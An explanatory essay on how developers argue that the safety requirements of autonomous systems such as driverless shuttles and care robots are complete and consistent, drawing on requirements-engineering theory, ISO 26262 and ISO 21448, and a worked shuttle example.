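# Arguing that the safety requirements of autonomous systems are complete and consistent in open environments

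## Requirements, specifications and assumptions about the environment

Safety requirements are statements of what a system must do, or must never do, for its risks to be acceptable. Developers of cars, aircraft and industrial machines write them early and later have to argue that the whole set is complete, meaning that a system meeting every requirement would be safe, and consistent, meaning that the requirements do not contradict one another. Both claims are much harder to defend for autonomous systems such as driverless vehicles and care robots, which choose their own actions in surroundings that nobody can list in advance.

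A hazard is a state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm, such as a bus failing to slow for a pedestrian. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. A safety goal is a top-level safety requirement for the whole system, from which developers derive detailed requirements for its brakes, sensors and software. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, under which the developer intends the system to work. An assurance argument, which many industries call a safety case, is a structured case that the system is acceptably safe. It sets out its claims, evidence and assumptions so that others can check them.

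An invented example will carry much of the discussion. A driverless shuttle travels at 25 km/h with passengers on board, some of them standing. Its reaction time is 0.5 s, meaning that half a second passes between a person's appearance in its path and the start of braking. It has two safety requirements:

- R1: the shuttle shall stop before reaching any person in its path.
- R2: the shuttle shall not brake harder than 2.5 m/s², because passengers stand.

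R1 protects people on the road and R2 protects people on board. The two requirements can conflict when someone appears close ahead. R2's limit is a plausible one. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020), a paper on hazard analysis for automated driving, uses 3 m/s² in a hypothetical example as the point beyond which braking is uncomfortable.

### The world and the machine

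R1 is about people and a path, but the shuttle's computer has no direct access to either. It receives camera images, laser range measurements and wheel speeds, and it sends commands to a motor and a brake. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson spent much of the 1990s studying this gap between what people want from a machine and what the machine can sense and do. *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997) presents their framework in its mature form. Zave later wrote that the environment is "not the most important thing--it is the only thing" when it comes to requirements.

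*Terminology*, a University of Waterloo course page, reproduces the paper's definitions. The environment is the part of the real world that matters to the project, and the machine is the computer-based device that developers will build and connect to it. A requirement (R) describes the environment as people would like it to be because of the machine. A domain assumption (K, for knowledge) describes the environment as it is without the machine or in spite of it. A specification (S) also describes what people want, but developers can implement it directly to help meet the requirement.

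*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) gives three rules for a requirement to be directly implementable. It must mention only events and states that the machine shares with its environment, such as a signal on a wire. It must constrain only what the machine itself controls, and it must make each action depend on what has already happened, never on the future. R1 breaks all three rules. It mentions a person, who is not a signal, it constrains the motion of the shuttle when the computer controls a brake command, and "before reaching" refers to an event that has not occurred yet. R2 comes closer, but it limits the deceleration that passengers feel, which depends on the slope of the road and the state of the brakes as well as on the command.

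Jackson and Zave's own example is a turnstile at a zoo. The customer wants entries never to exceed payments. The machine can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, but not entries, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. It cannot make anybody pay, so it has to prevent unpaid entries by locking the barrier. This works only because of two facts about the turnstile, that each entry follows a separate push and that nobody can push a locked barrier. In their lecture slides *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) give a similar example about a public park and add an easily overlooked assumption, that the fence is too high to jump and too deep to burrow under.

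The three kinds of statement fit together in one relation:

K, S ⊢ R

K and S together entail R, meaning that the requirement holds in every possible course of events in which the assumptions hold and the machine meets its specification. In *From Worlds to Machines*, a review of Jackson's work, van Lamsweerde calls such an entailment a satisfaction argument and requires that the statements in K and S be consistent with each other. If K and S contradict each other, no course of events satisfies both, so the entailment holds trivially for any R, even an absurd one, and proving it gives no support to the requirement.

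For the shuttle, S might be: when the detection software reports a person in the path, command the brakes and hold them until the wheel speed is zero. Deriving R1 from S requires at least four assumptions in K: the detection software reports every person in the path; the brakes and the road surface slow the shuttle as commanded; nobody enters the path within the shuttle's stopping distance; and zero wheel speed means that the shuttle is standing still. The ODD can support some of these assumptions, for instance by excluding ice, but ice can still form on the road despite the exclusion.

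The accuracy of the detection software is an assumption only if the detector lies outside the boundary of the machine. This is the case when developers are writing only the braking software, so the detector is part of the environment and its accuracy belongs to K. If they are also building the detector, they are responsible for its accuracy. Van Lamsweerde observes that this boundary is rarely fixed when a project starts, and that choosing it is part of the work.

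### When the machine works and the requirement fails

The relation guarantees R only while K is true. The standard illustration is an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw airport on a rainy day. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft on the ground and is dangerous in the air, so the requirement, as Godfrey and colleagues simplify it, is that the aircraft may engage reverse thrust if and only if it is moving on the runway. The software had no direct measure of that, but it did have sensors that emit pulses as the wheels turn. The reasoning then ran as follows:

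- S: allow reverse thrust if and only if there are wheel pulses.
- K1: there are wheel pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- K2: the wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

The requirement follows validly from these three statements. On a wet runway, however, a tyre can ride up on a film of water and slide without turning. The aircraft was then moving on the runway with its wheels still, so K2 was false. The software blocked reverse thrust exactly as specified, and the aircraft overshot the runway. Godfrey and colleagues give the false assumption as the reason for the crash, whereas van Lamsweerde writes only that the incident "might have resulted" from it. Van Lamsweerde's more careful wording is preferable for describing the accident, though the logical point does not depend on it.

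Van Lamsweerde's running example is a car handbrake that should release when the driver wants to set off. No sensor detects what the driver wants, so the specification is to release the brake when the motor-speed signal rises. The assumptions are that the motor speeds up exactly when someone presses the accelerator, and that someone presses the accelerator exactly when the driver wants to leave. On a hot day the air conditioner starts, the motor speeds up, and the handbrake releases even though the driver wanted to stay put. Every component worked correctly, but the developers had overlooked the air conditioner, which, as van Lamsweerde points out, seems to have nothing to do with handbrakes. One repair is to ignore rises in motor speed that come from the air conditioner, and another is to use a button instead of motor speed.

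Assumptions also differ in how far anyone can rely on them. Van Lamsweerde separates laws of nature, which always hold, from hypotheses about the conditions of use ("handbrakes are never used below temperatures of –50°") and from expectations about people, for example that drivers who want to start will press the pedal. A machine cannot enforce an expectation. In the shuttle's case, the assumption that nobody steps out right in front of it is an expectation about every pedestrian on the route. Assumptions can also go out of date, for example when a new bus stop or school gate changes where people cross.

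If the entailment fails, Godfrey and colleagues list three repairs: strengthen the specification, strengthen the assumptions, or weaken the requirement. In their traffic-light example, a light that never shows green in two crossing directions prevents collisions only if drivers obey it and their cars work. Designers could go as far as specifying steel walls that pop up on red, which would remove the need to assume that drivers obey. Jackson and Zave instead weakened a requirement in their zoo example. Their customer also wanted everyone who has paid to be able to enter, but no turnstile can ensure this because a queue or a police cordon may be in the way. The weaker requirement is that the machine itself will not prevent entry.

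Strengthening the assumptions is the easiest repair to make on paper and the easiest to abuse. In another of Godfrey and colleagues' examples, the gate at a railway crossing must be down whenever a train is in the crossing, and the specification is to lower the gate when an approaching train is 200 m away. This is not enough by itself, but it becomes enough if the gate is assumed to come down in 10 s and trains are assumed to travel slower than 72 km/h, which is 200 m in 10 s. A train at 90 km/h covers the 200 m in 8 s and arrives while the gate is still moving. Adding the speed assumption to K does not slow that train, so the developer needs evidence that the assumption holds, such as an enforced speed limit on the line.

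Another problem with the crossing is that its requirement, R, covers only trains and gates. Cars and pedestrians may already be on the tracks when the gate starts to fall, and Godfrey and colleagues ask whether they have time to clear and whether the gate might get in their way. A proof of K, S ⊢ R would not reveal this, because the entailment can hold even when R leaves out the people the crossing exists to protect.

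Godfrey and colleagues distinguish between proving things about a model, which is mathematics, and proving that the model is correct, which is empirical. Whether the environment assumptions K and the specification S entail the requirements R is a mathematical question once someone has written all three down precisely. Whether K is true and whether R covers everything it should are empirical questions. Godfrey and colleagues add that even S is no longer a precise statement for components that developers train on data instead of programming.

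### Deriving safety goals under ISO 26262

The top-level requirements for road vehicles usually come from ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on functional safety, which concerns hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers the concept phase, in which developers define the function under study and then carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA).

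In the procedure Warg and colleagues describe, analysts look for hazards and for the operational situations in which each hazard could lead to an accident. They call each pairing of a hazard and a situation a hazardous event. For each one, they judge the severity of the possible injuries, the exposure (how often the vehicle is in that situation) and the controllability (whether the people involved could still avoid the accident). If the risk needs reducing, they assign the event an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines four levels, from A, the least stringent, to D, the most stringent. Finally, the analysts write safety goals that cover every hazardous event with an ASIL.

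Warg and colleagues use the example of an electronically controlled brake in an ordinary car. The hazard is that a fault inside the vehicle limits braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. This is dangerous when, for example, the car approaches a pedestrian or cyclist at high speed and the driver expects it to brake harder than it now can. The analysts try to establish how often drivers need to brake much harder than 4 m/s² to avoid an accident. For a car with a human driver, they can get this from statistics on how people drive, because the brake does not influence which situations the driver gets into.

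The result should be a complete set of safety goals. Warg and colleagues call the set complete if fulfilling all the goals makes the function functionally safe. This is Zave and Jackson's relation one level up, with the safety goals replacing S and functional safety replacing R. Developers must also produce a document that argues for the completeness and consistency of the goals, and a reviewer with the highest degree of independence in the standard must confirm it. ISO describes a confirmation review as a check that a document offers "sufficient and convincing evidence" of its contribution to functional safety. Warg and colleagues explain that these requirements are strict because all later development work starts from the safety goals and so will not add any that are missing.

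### Harm without a fault: ISO 21448

Part 3 of ISO 26262 explicitly excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when nothing is broken. This is reasonable for an airbag controller, but it leaves a large gap for a shuttle that has to recognise people. If the camera, computer and brakes all work as designed but the detection software misses a person in dark clothes at dusk, that person is in as much danger as if a component had malfunctioned.

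ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that can arise even when nothing in the vehicle has failed. Developers using ISO 26262 assume that the intended function is safe and look for faults that make the vehicle deviate from it. Under ISO 21448, they examine the intended function itself for two kinds of weakness, called functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency of specification is an inadequate description of what the vehicle or one of its parts should do. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a camera's inability to cope with low sun. Either can have no effect until a particular circumstance, called a triggering condition, makes it cause hazardous behaviour. Triggering conditions include reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver not paying attention while a driver-assistance system is on. The standard does not cover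 deliberate abuse or cyberattacks.

ISO 21448 also sorts the scenarios a vehicle may meet into four areas, according to whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. For the shuttle, a pedestrian in plain view at noon is a known scenario that is not hazardous. A bend where the evening sun blinds the camera becomes a known hazardous scenario once a test drive reveals it, and the developers can then change the sensor, restrict the hours of service or reroute the shuttle. Unknown scenarios that are not hazardous do no harm, though nobody can count them. Scenarios that are both unknown and hazardous are the most difficult to deal with. Engineers can give examples of them only in hindsight, because a scenario such as the detector mistaking a person in a carnival costume for a bush becomes known as soon as someone writes it down.

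Developers try to shrink the areas of known and unknown hazardous scenarios by fixing the problems they know about and searching for ones they do not. These areas are only illustrative, since no one can measure the unknown one. ISO 21448 requires developers to set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, evaluate known and unknown hazardous scenarios separately, and keep watching for problems once the vehicles are in service. Safety goals under ISO 26262 must be complete before the rest of development can rely on them, whereas ISO 21448 allows a vehicle to go on sale while some hazardous scenarios are still unknown, provided that its developers can make a credible case that the risk from them is small.

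## Why open environments and greater autonomy make requirements harder to state

On a fenced factory site, the shuttle's developers could list nearly everything it might meet. Staff would cross at marked points, the surface would stay dry, and nobody would ride a scooter. On a public street, they could never finish such a list, and every assumption in K would be harder to defend. The shuttle also has no driver to cope with whatever the developers left out. These are separate difficulties for people writing requirements, although most autonomous systems involve both.

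### Open contexts

An open context is an operating environment that nobody can fully describe at design time, because it is too varied or keeps changing. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019) defines it more strictly, as a context with infinitely many characteristics, possible interactions and effects. No formal description of it can therefore be complete, and new characteristics, interactions and effects can appear suddenly after a system has gone into service.

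A one-sentence requirement can cover infinitely many cases, as R2 does by limiting every braking manoeuvre the shuttle could make. It is harder to decide which of the street's endless features matter to safety, and Poddey and colleagues argue that developers cannot settle this by studying the street alone. They describe any engineering task as a triangle of purpose (what the system is for), context (where it will operate) and realization (the system that developers build). They argue that in an open context nobody can describe any of the three completely, and that each description depends on the other two.

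A system's purpose is hard to state in an open environment. Customers and developers can usually say what the system should do in a particular setting once someone describes it to them, but nobody can think of all the settings that matter. So people write their expectations in abstract terms, and the same sentence can mean different things in different settings. For example, R1 requires the shuttle to stop before reaching any person in its path. A cyclist riding ahead at the same speed is in its path, but nobody wants the shuttle to stop when it could simply follow. Poddey and colleagues use "aimed purpose" for what people actually want and "intended purpose" for what they have written down.

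Which parts of the context are relevant depends on how the system is built. Metal structures beside the road matter to a vehicle with radar, while heat radiation is probably irrelevant unless the vehicle has a sensor that responds to it. If the shuttle's developers add radar to help the camera in low sun, they also have to consider the metal bridge on the route. This dependence also weakens statistical arguments, which need test drives that represent real operation. Nobody can judge whether a sample is representative without first working out what is relevant to the particular vehicle and its purpose.

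The implemented system is also hard to describe completely, because the behaviour of a complex system emerges from how its parts interact. The finished shuttle may behave differently than its developers expect.

Poddey and colleagues imagine an omniscient observer who could sort every combination of purpose, context and realization into those that are perfectly valid, meaning free of all risk, and those that are not. Developers would then need only verification, which compares two explicit descriptions, in this case the design and the known boundary. Since nobody can draw that boundary, developers also need validation, which checks whether their descriptions suit the real purpose and the real environment. Poddey and colleagues conclude that no complex system in an open context will ever be perfectly valid. Developers should aim for a system without unreasonable risk, although the risk that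 society tolerates changes over time.

### How a wrong model can pass its tests

Developers turn a wish into a requirement, the requirement into a specification, and the specification into software, each time replacing one description with another. Poddey and colleagues call each step a deduction, using the word loosely enough to include generalising from observations. The new description can stand in for the old one only under certain assumptions, many of which developers make without noticing. If an assumption is false, the two descriptions differ in their effects, and Poddey and colleagues call this difference the deductive gap. In the Warsaw landing, the gap was between "moving on the runway" and "wheel pulses".

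Testing often misses such gaps because the tests rest on the same assumptions as the requirements. Suppose the shuttle's developers assume that people in the road are standing or walking. They write the detector's requirements on that basis, then train and test it on upright people. The detector passes thousands of tests, but when someone slips on wet leaves and lies in the road, the shuttle does not brake. Poddey and colleagues call such test results a misleading argument, because they appear to support a false belief, and consider this much more harmful than missing evidence. That seems right, because a reviewer can notice missing evidence but has no reason to look further after seeing a long record of passed tests.

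They sort the possible outcomes by whether the system behaves as its developers' model predicts and whether that behaviour is acceptable. The table below simplifies their scheme.

| | Acceptable behaviour | Unacceptable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **As the model predicts** | The goal of development | Tests based on the model can find the problem |
| **Different from the prediction** | The system is safe by luck, and tests may seem to confirm the wrong model | Tests based on the model cannot find the problem |

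Developers can easily overlook that a system is safe only by luck. The shuttle's detector might be responding to the striped poles beside each crossing rather than to people, and so brake in the right places. Tests on the route would suggest that it recognises people until the city removed the poles. To catch such cases, Poddey and colleagues want developers to check assumptions by methods that do not share the model's limits. These include assumption monitors, which report during operation when a domain assumption no longer holds.

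Careful work at a later stage cannot repair an early omission, which is why ISO 26262 is so strict about safety goals. If the system-level requirements leave out people lying in the road, the software requirements will leave them out too, even if the software team refines what it was given perfectly. Someone has to return to the level where the omission happened and redo the work from there. Poddey and colleagues' analysis is conceptual and does not measure how often tests mislead developers in this way.

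### What people mean and what they write down

In 2015, *How to Reach Complete Safety Requirement Refinement for Autonomous Vehicles* described part of this problem as an increasing semantic gap in automated driving, caused by more complex systems and by tasks that people define only implicitly. It recommended adding refinement steps between the top-level safety goals and the detailed requirements, and changing ISO 26262 to prescribe them. Smaller steps are easier to review individually. Under Poddey and colleagues' analysis, however, each added step is another deduction with its own assumptions, so refinement makes the gap easier to inspect but doesn't guarantee that it closes.

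*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) defines the semantic gap as the difference between the implicit intentions for a system and the explicit specification that developers use to build it. The paper traces the gap to the complexity and unpredictability of both the environment and the system, and to the transfer of decisions from people to the system. Woodlief's *Bridging the Semantic Gap between Autonomous Vehicle Requirements and Complex Sensor Data* uses the term differently, for the distance between a requirement and what sensors record.

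Their medical example shows that these causes also arise away from roads. The AI Clinician is an advisory system for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening condition that can follow infection. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It uses 48 variables to place each patient in one of 750 states, and its developers trained it to recommend actions likely to move patients towards states with higher scores.

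Doctors want the system to help cure the patient, which is a broader aim than reaching a higher-scoring state. The system uses only the patient's present state, not their history, and has only the electronic record to work from. Some fluid losses never enter that record, so the system might recommend more fluid when a clinician at the bedside could tell that the patient already has too much. Specialists also disagree about the best balance of fluids and vasopressors, so a specification has no single agreed intention to capture.

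The AI Clinician leaves the final decision to a doctor, although Burton and colleagues warn that busy doctors may stop questioning its advice. A driverless vehicle has no person to make the final decision, so its specification has to determine what it does in every situation, including those in which no completely safe option remains. The specification also has to cover judgements that drivers make without thinking of them as rules, such as crossing a solid centre line to get round an obstacle. A vehicle that refused to cross would obey the law, but other drivers might not expect it to stop, and one could run into the back of it.

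### From a braking function to a whole journey

Handing decisions to the system also changes what a manufacturer promises. With an electronically controlled brake, the manufacturer promises a particular function with a stated performance, such as a certain deceleration on dry asphalt. With an automated driving system, it promises something closer to "drive safely from point A to B", as Warg and colleagues put it, and it promises this to other road users as well as passengers. A brake that delivers 4 m/s² when it should deliver 8 has plainly failed, but it is much less clear what counts as failing to drive safely.

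A rule such as "never exceed the speed limit" is precise enough to test, but a vehicle can obey it and still drive dangerously. Warg and colleagues doubt that anyone could show that a set of such rules is complete, or prove that following them would result in safe behaviour.

*Defining Autonomous Functions Using Iterative Hazard Analysis and Requirements Refinement* points out that the 2011 edition of ISO 26262 treats each function of a conventional car as a complete scope for safety work and leaves everything outside it to the driver. Without a driver, the hazard analysis has to consider whether the vehicle's functions together are enough for it to operate by itself. A shuttle with sound brake and door controllers could still be unsafe if neither controller's development team had considered a passenger's coat getting caught in the door as the shuttle pulls away.

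The driver also used to notice when conditions had become unsuitable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that showing a vehicle is safe within its ODD is no longer enough, because some actor has to keep it there, and by default this is the vehicle itself. Excluding ice from the shuttle's ODD therefore creates new requirements. The shuttle has to recognise ice, or conditions in which ice is likely, and then drive on the excluded surface to reach a safe place to stop.

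### When the system chooses its own situations

The hazard analysis in ISO 26262 uses exposure, how often each situation occurs, as an input. Warg and colleagues object that an automated vehicle's exposure depends on its own earlier decisions, so analysts cannot treat it as a fixed input.

The shuttle's stopping distance shows how strong this effect can be. At 25 km/h, or 6.9 m/s, the shuttle travels about 3.5 m during its reaction time of 0.5 s and another 9.6 m while braking at R2's limit of 2.5 m/s², for a total of about 13.1 m. At 15 km/h the total is about 5.6 m. If the shuttle slows to 15 km/h beside parked cars, it can therefore stop within R2's limit for a person who steps out 8 m ahead, which it could not do at 25 km/h. The pedestrians behave as before, but the situation "person appears within the stopping distance" becomes rarer. A different decision could make it more common, such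 as taking a side street past a school to avoid a traffic jam.

Warg and colleagues apply the same reasoning to their example of a brake fault that limits deceleration to 4 m/s². The fault can surprise a human driver, but an automated vehicle can slow down and leave more room if its decision software has information about the fault. If its designers have also programmed it to treat braking above 3 m/s² as uncomfortable, it should very rarely need much more than 4 m/s² anyway. Whether the fault is dangerous depends on how the vehicle drives and on whether its decision software has correct information about the brakes.

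This makes the process circular, because analysts need exposure figures to derive the safety goals, developers need the safety goals to design the driving behaviour, and the driving behaviour determines the exposure. If the analysts assume that the shuttle always slows beside parked cars, they may give a low rating to hazards that are acceptable only because it slows. They could then leave out the requirement to slow down, because the risk it controls already looks small.

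Developers can still estimate exposure by simulating the shuttle or recording its journeys. But each estimate applies to one version of the driving software, and a later update that makes the shuttle less hesitant could invalidate it. Frequencies also vary by place and season, as with snow, which is common only in winter. Warg and colleagues would rather give the vehicle up-to-date local data than fix one figure in the analysis. Their proposed replacement, the Quantitative Risk Norm, limits how often harms of each severity may occur, so it can produce safety goals without a list of situations.

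Conventional safety engineering is still useful here. Warg and colleagues keep the objectives of the hazard analysis but change its method. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues likewise hold that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems, although developers must supplement them.

### Restricting the task

In practice, developers most often respond by giving the system less to do. Burton and colleagues describe highway systems that work only on certain stretches of road, in limited weather and without overtaking, and urban vehicles that stay within areas mapped in detail. Developers can also confine machine learning to narrow functions, add independent sensors, or keep a safety driver on board. All these measures either reduce what the system can do or add components and cost. Removing the doctor's clinical impressions from the AI Clinician's inputs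 also simplified its task, but it left out information that matters.

Restricting the conditions in which a system operates can also introduce hazards. In the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020), Simon Burton notes that a vehicle limited to certain lighting conditions has to measure the light continuously. If a human driver has to take over whenever conditions fall outside the limits, tighter limits mean more handovers, which are risky in themselves. Burton recommends starting with a small set of scenarios and expanding it as evidence accumulates, while accepting that some doubt will remain about whether the requirements are complete.

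### Whether learning can replace specification

Machine learning seems to offer a way round the difficulty of stating requirements, because a system that can learn a task from examples may not need a specification of it. Developers train a person detector on examples because nobody can write down what a person looks like in every posture, coat and light. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes a trained model as a learned specification derived from data.

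Burton and colleagues accept that learning suits such tasks, but they point out that developers, who no longer have to write the intended behaviour as a procedure, must now show that the learned behaviour matches the intention. In their example, a classifier gives an 83% probability that part of a video frame contains a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human viewer, it gives the same object a 26% probability of being a person and 67% of being a road sign. Calling the second answer a mistake requires a standard that did not come from the classifier, because if the model is the only specification, whatever it does is correct by definition.

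This reply shows that developers need some requirements on the system's behaviour, but not that they need a detailed specification of every component. A supporter of learning could point out that society licenses human drivers without such a specification and judges them largely by results. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers, over well over 100 million driverless miles. This record is strong evidence about the system and places that produced it. It still depends on a requirement, because someone chose to count serious injuries, and a developer with a new vehicle needs a safety argument before the vehicle has driven those miles.

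Developers can also specify a learned component after training it. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) does this with perception contracts, which give the set of outputs that the perception software may produce for each state of the vehicle. The software's outputs must fall within that set over a stated part of the environment, and the vehicle must remain safe whichever of those outputs the controller receives. For the shuttle, a simple contract might allow an error of up to 1 m in the reported distance to a person. Engineers could then prove that the brakes respond soon enough without describing what a person looks like. In earlier work, researchers used such contracts to prove that a car stays in its lane. Such a proof covers only the stated part of the environment, however, so the developers still have to argue that the vehicle will not meet conditions outside it.

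### End-to-end driving and general-purpose models

A contract of this kind needs an identifiable output to constrain. Many driving systems have such outputs because their developers divide the task into parts. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a requirements framework for machine learning systems, requires a perception component to always detect when a pedestrian is crossing and a braking component to brake when one is. If the vehicle fails to stop, engineers can ask which component broke its requirement.

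End-to-end systems turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands or a planned path, and their developers train the whole chain together. The requirements on the vehicle stay the same, but a purely end-to-end system need not contain a separate signal that means "person ahead", so engineers have nowhere obvious to attach the requirement on perception. *UniSTPA* (2025) addresses this by extending hazard analysis to the model's internal layers and to the whole life cycle, including data preparation and training. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (August 2026) found that public evidence for these systems' safety still consists mainly of benchmark scores, and that formal verification is much less developed. It predicts that practical systems will need additional mechanisms to monitor or constrain the learned planner while it drives.

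Companies disagree about how far to rely on end-to-end systems. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building them, while Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai said that purely end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. Waymo has direct experience of both designs, but Axios notes that it also has a commercial interest in the answer, because stricter safety standards would favour the company with the longest record.

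Foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and used for many purposes, widen the range of tasks a robot can be given. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude that exhaustive specification is infeasible for such robots because tasks and circumstances combine without practical limit. Robot safety used to mean mostly staying within physical limits, such as avoiding collisions and keeping forces low. A robot that takes spoken instructions in a kitchen can respect all of those limits and still place a soft toy on a hot stove. Its safety also depends on whether people can predict and understand its behaviour, and their expectations differ and change.

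Kim and colleagues propose separate safety layers that check the robot's plans and movements and that the model cannot bypass. These layers limit the damage when a model makes a poor decision, but they also need requirements. Kim and colleagues criticise existing physical filters for relying on engineers to define unsafe states in advance, and existing plan checkers for often assuming that the safety specification is complete or correct. Combining several layers covers more kinds of harm, but someone still has to decide that toys should not be placed on stoves, or rely on another model to infer it.

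Foundation models may also help people write requirements. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that safety requirements are scattered across regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and unspoken expectations. It proposes using models to draw candidate requirements from these sources, then using formal consistency checks, empirical evidence and human reviewers to decide which to keep. A model might well suggest the case the shuttle's developers forgot, a person lying in the road, but there would be no proof that its list was complete, just as there was none for the developers' list.

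## What it means for a set of safety requirements to be complete

A set of requirements can be complete only with respect to something else. Meyer (2019) explains in *Are my requirements complete?* that without such a reference, developers who wanted to know whether a specification was complete would need a fuller description of what people want and what the environment imposes, and would then have to ask whether that description was complete. A 1998 standard from the engineering association IEEE gives three criteria for completeness. Meyer dismisses the first, that the document includes all requirements, as a tautology.

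Developers can still compare their requirements with a reference they have written down, such as a list of hazards. This gives relative completeness, which Becker (2024), in *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts*, considers the only kind that anyone can define. The table lists six senses of completeness, each with its own reference. A world model is an explicit description of the objects, quantities and possible behaviours in the environment.

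| Sense | A set of requirements is complete if |
|---|---|
| **Internal** | it gives a response for every input, state and timing case that the specification itself allows |
| **Hazard** | it covers every hazard that the analysts have identified |
| **Environment** | it ensures acceptable behaviour in every situation that a stated world model or ODD allows |
| **Goal** | the specification and the domain assumptions together entail the goal |
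| **Risk** | a system that meets every requirement keeps total risk below a stated limit |
| **Societal** | a system that meets every requirement behaves as law and society expect |

### A person under the shuttle

Suppose the shuttle's developers have added a third requirement to R1 and R2:

- R3: after a collision, the shuttle shall pull over to the side of the road within 60 s, so that it does not block traffic.

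The shuttle hits a pedestrian, who ends up underneath it, between the wheels. R1 no longer helps, because the shuttle has already reached the person. No requirement in the set calls for checking under the shuttle, so it pulls over and drags the person, much as a Cruise robotaxi did in San Francisco in 2023. Whether a review would have found the missing requirement depends on which sense of completeness the reviewers used.

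**Internal completeness** is the easiest to check, because it needs nothing beyond the specification. *Completeness, robustness, and safety in real-time software requirements specification* defines it as closure: the specification answers every question that its own contents raise. Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues (1991), in *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems*, developed criteria of this kind for software that controls physical processes. Leveson (2000), in *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems*, explains them with a state machine, a model in which the software is always in one of a finite number of states and changes state when a stated condition holds. Three of the rules are:

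- Every state has a transition for every possible input.
- In every state, at least one of the conditions for leaving it or staying in it is always true.
- Every state has a transition for the case in which no input arrives for a given time.

Suppose that after a collision the shuttle pulls over if the gap at the roadside is longer than 8 m and waits if it is shorter than 8 m. Neither condition holds when the gap is exactly 8 m, and a program can detect this missing case automatically. Once the developers have covered this case and added a rule for a sensor that sends no data, this state passes all three checks. It passes even with the person under the shuttle, because the shuttle has no sensor there and so no input to account for.

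Leveson acknowledges that these rules do not guarantee that a specification includes every assumption about the environment. The full list of criteria, which grew from 26 to about 60, also requires the software to use all its sensor inputs. A reviewer applying that criterion would notice an underbody camera whose images the software ignored. Leveson also reports that most accidents happen during start-up, shutdown or a change from normal to abnormal operation. A reviewer therefore has good reason to examine the minute after a collision closely, but still has to imagine what might be under the shuttle.

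Meyer recommends a related check, tabulating how every operation affects every quantity an observer can query. An empty cell in the row for "pull over" would reveal the omission, but only if someone had thought to include a column for people under the vehicle.

**Hazard completeness** means that the requirements cover every hazard on a list that comes from outside the specification. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) uses completeness in a similar sense, to mean that the requirements fully cover all the safety goals. Whether the shuttle's requirements pass this test depends on how the analysts worded the hazard. A reviewer can match "the shuttle hits a person" to R1, but will find no requirement that matches "the shuttle moves while a person is under it".

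A list can also discourage people from thinking about what is missing from it. Leveson describes experiments in which people given an incomplete description of a problem did worse than people given none. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran one such experiment with fault trees, diagrams of how failures can combine to cause an accident. Both novices and experts failed to consider what the diagrams left out.

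**Environment completeness** can find the omission only if the model can represent the omitted case. Becker's world model describes cars as rectangles on the road surface, with positions, speeds and equations of motion. If the shuttle's developers used a similar model, a person under the vehicle would be a small rectangle inside a larger one. They might well forbid overlaps, since solid bodies cannot occupy the same space, and that would exclude the case before any analysis began. An ODD is unlikely to help either, because someone can end up under the shuttle on any type of road and in any weather.

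**Goal completeness** is the relation K, S ⊢ R, which according to Zave can be used to determine exactly when requirements engineering is successfully finished. Suppose the goal is that no movement of the shuttle injures anyone. A developer who tries to prove this will get stuck at the pull-over manoeuvre, because the proof requires that nobody is under the shuttle when it moves off, and neither K nor S ensures that. The failed proof reveals the omission. A proof of R1 alone would not have revealed it, because R1 applies only before the shuttle reaches the person.

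Zowghi and Gervasi (2003), in *On the Interplay Between Consistency, Completeness, and Correctness in Requirements Evolution*, first required an automatic office gate to admit anyone with an authorised identity card, then refined this into a rule that the gate opens when someone swipes such a card. They could not prove that the new rule satisfied the original requirement, because someone with a valid card in a pocket would stay outside. They completed the proof by assuming that people have no card unless they swipe one. That assumption does little harm at an office gate. The shuttle's developers could complete their own proof just as easily by assuming that nobody remains under the shuttle after a collision, but this would not make a person underneath any safer.

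A set of requirements can achieve **risk completeness** despite an omission. Suppose the limit is one death per 100 million km, the missing check causes 0.2 deaths over that distance, and everything else causes 0.7. The total of 0.9 is within the limit, so the set is complete without the check. If people ended up under the shuttle four times as often, the total would be 1.5 and the same set would be incomplete.

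Analysts can include the 0.2 in a forecast only if they have thought of the case. A death rate measured in service includes deaths from causes that nobody listed, which checking against a list would miss, but it can include them only after they have happened. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) calls it a particular challenge to argue at design time that the remaining risk will be reasonable.

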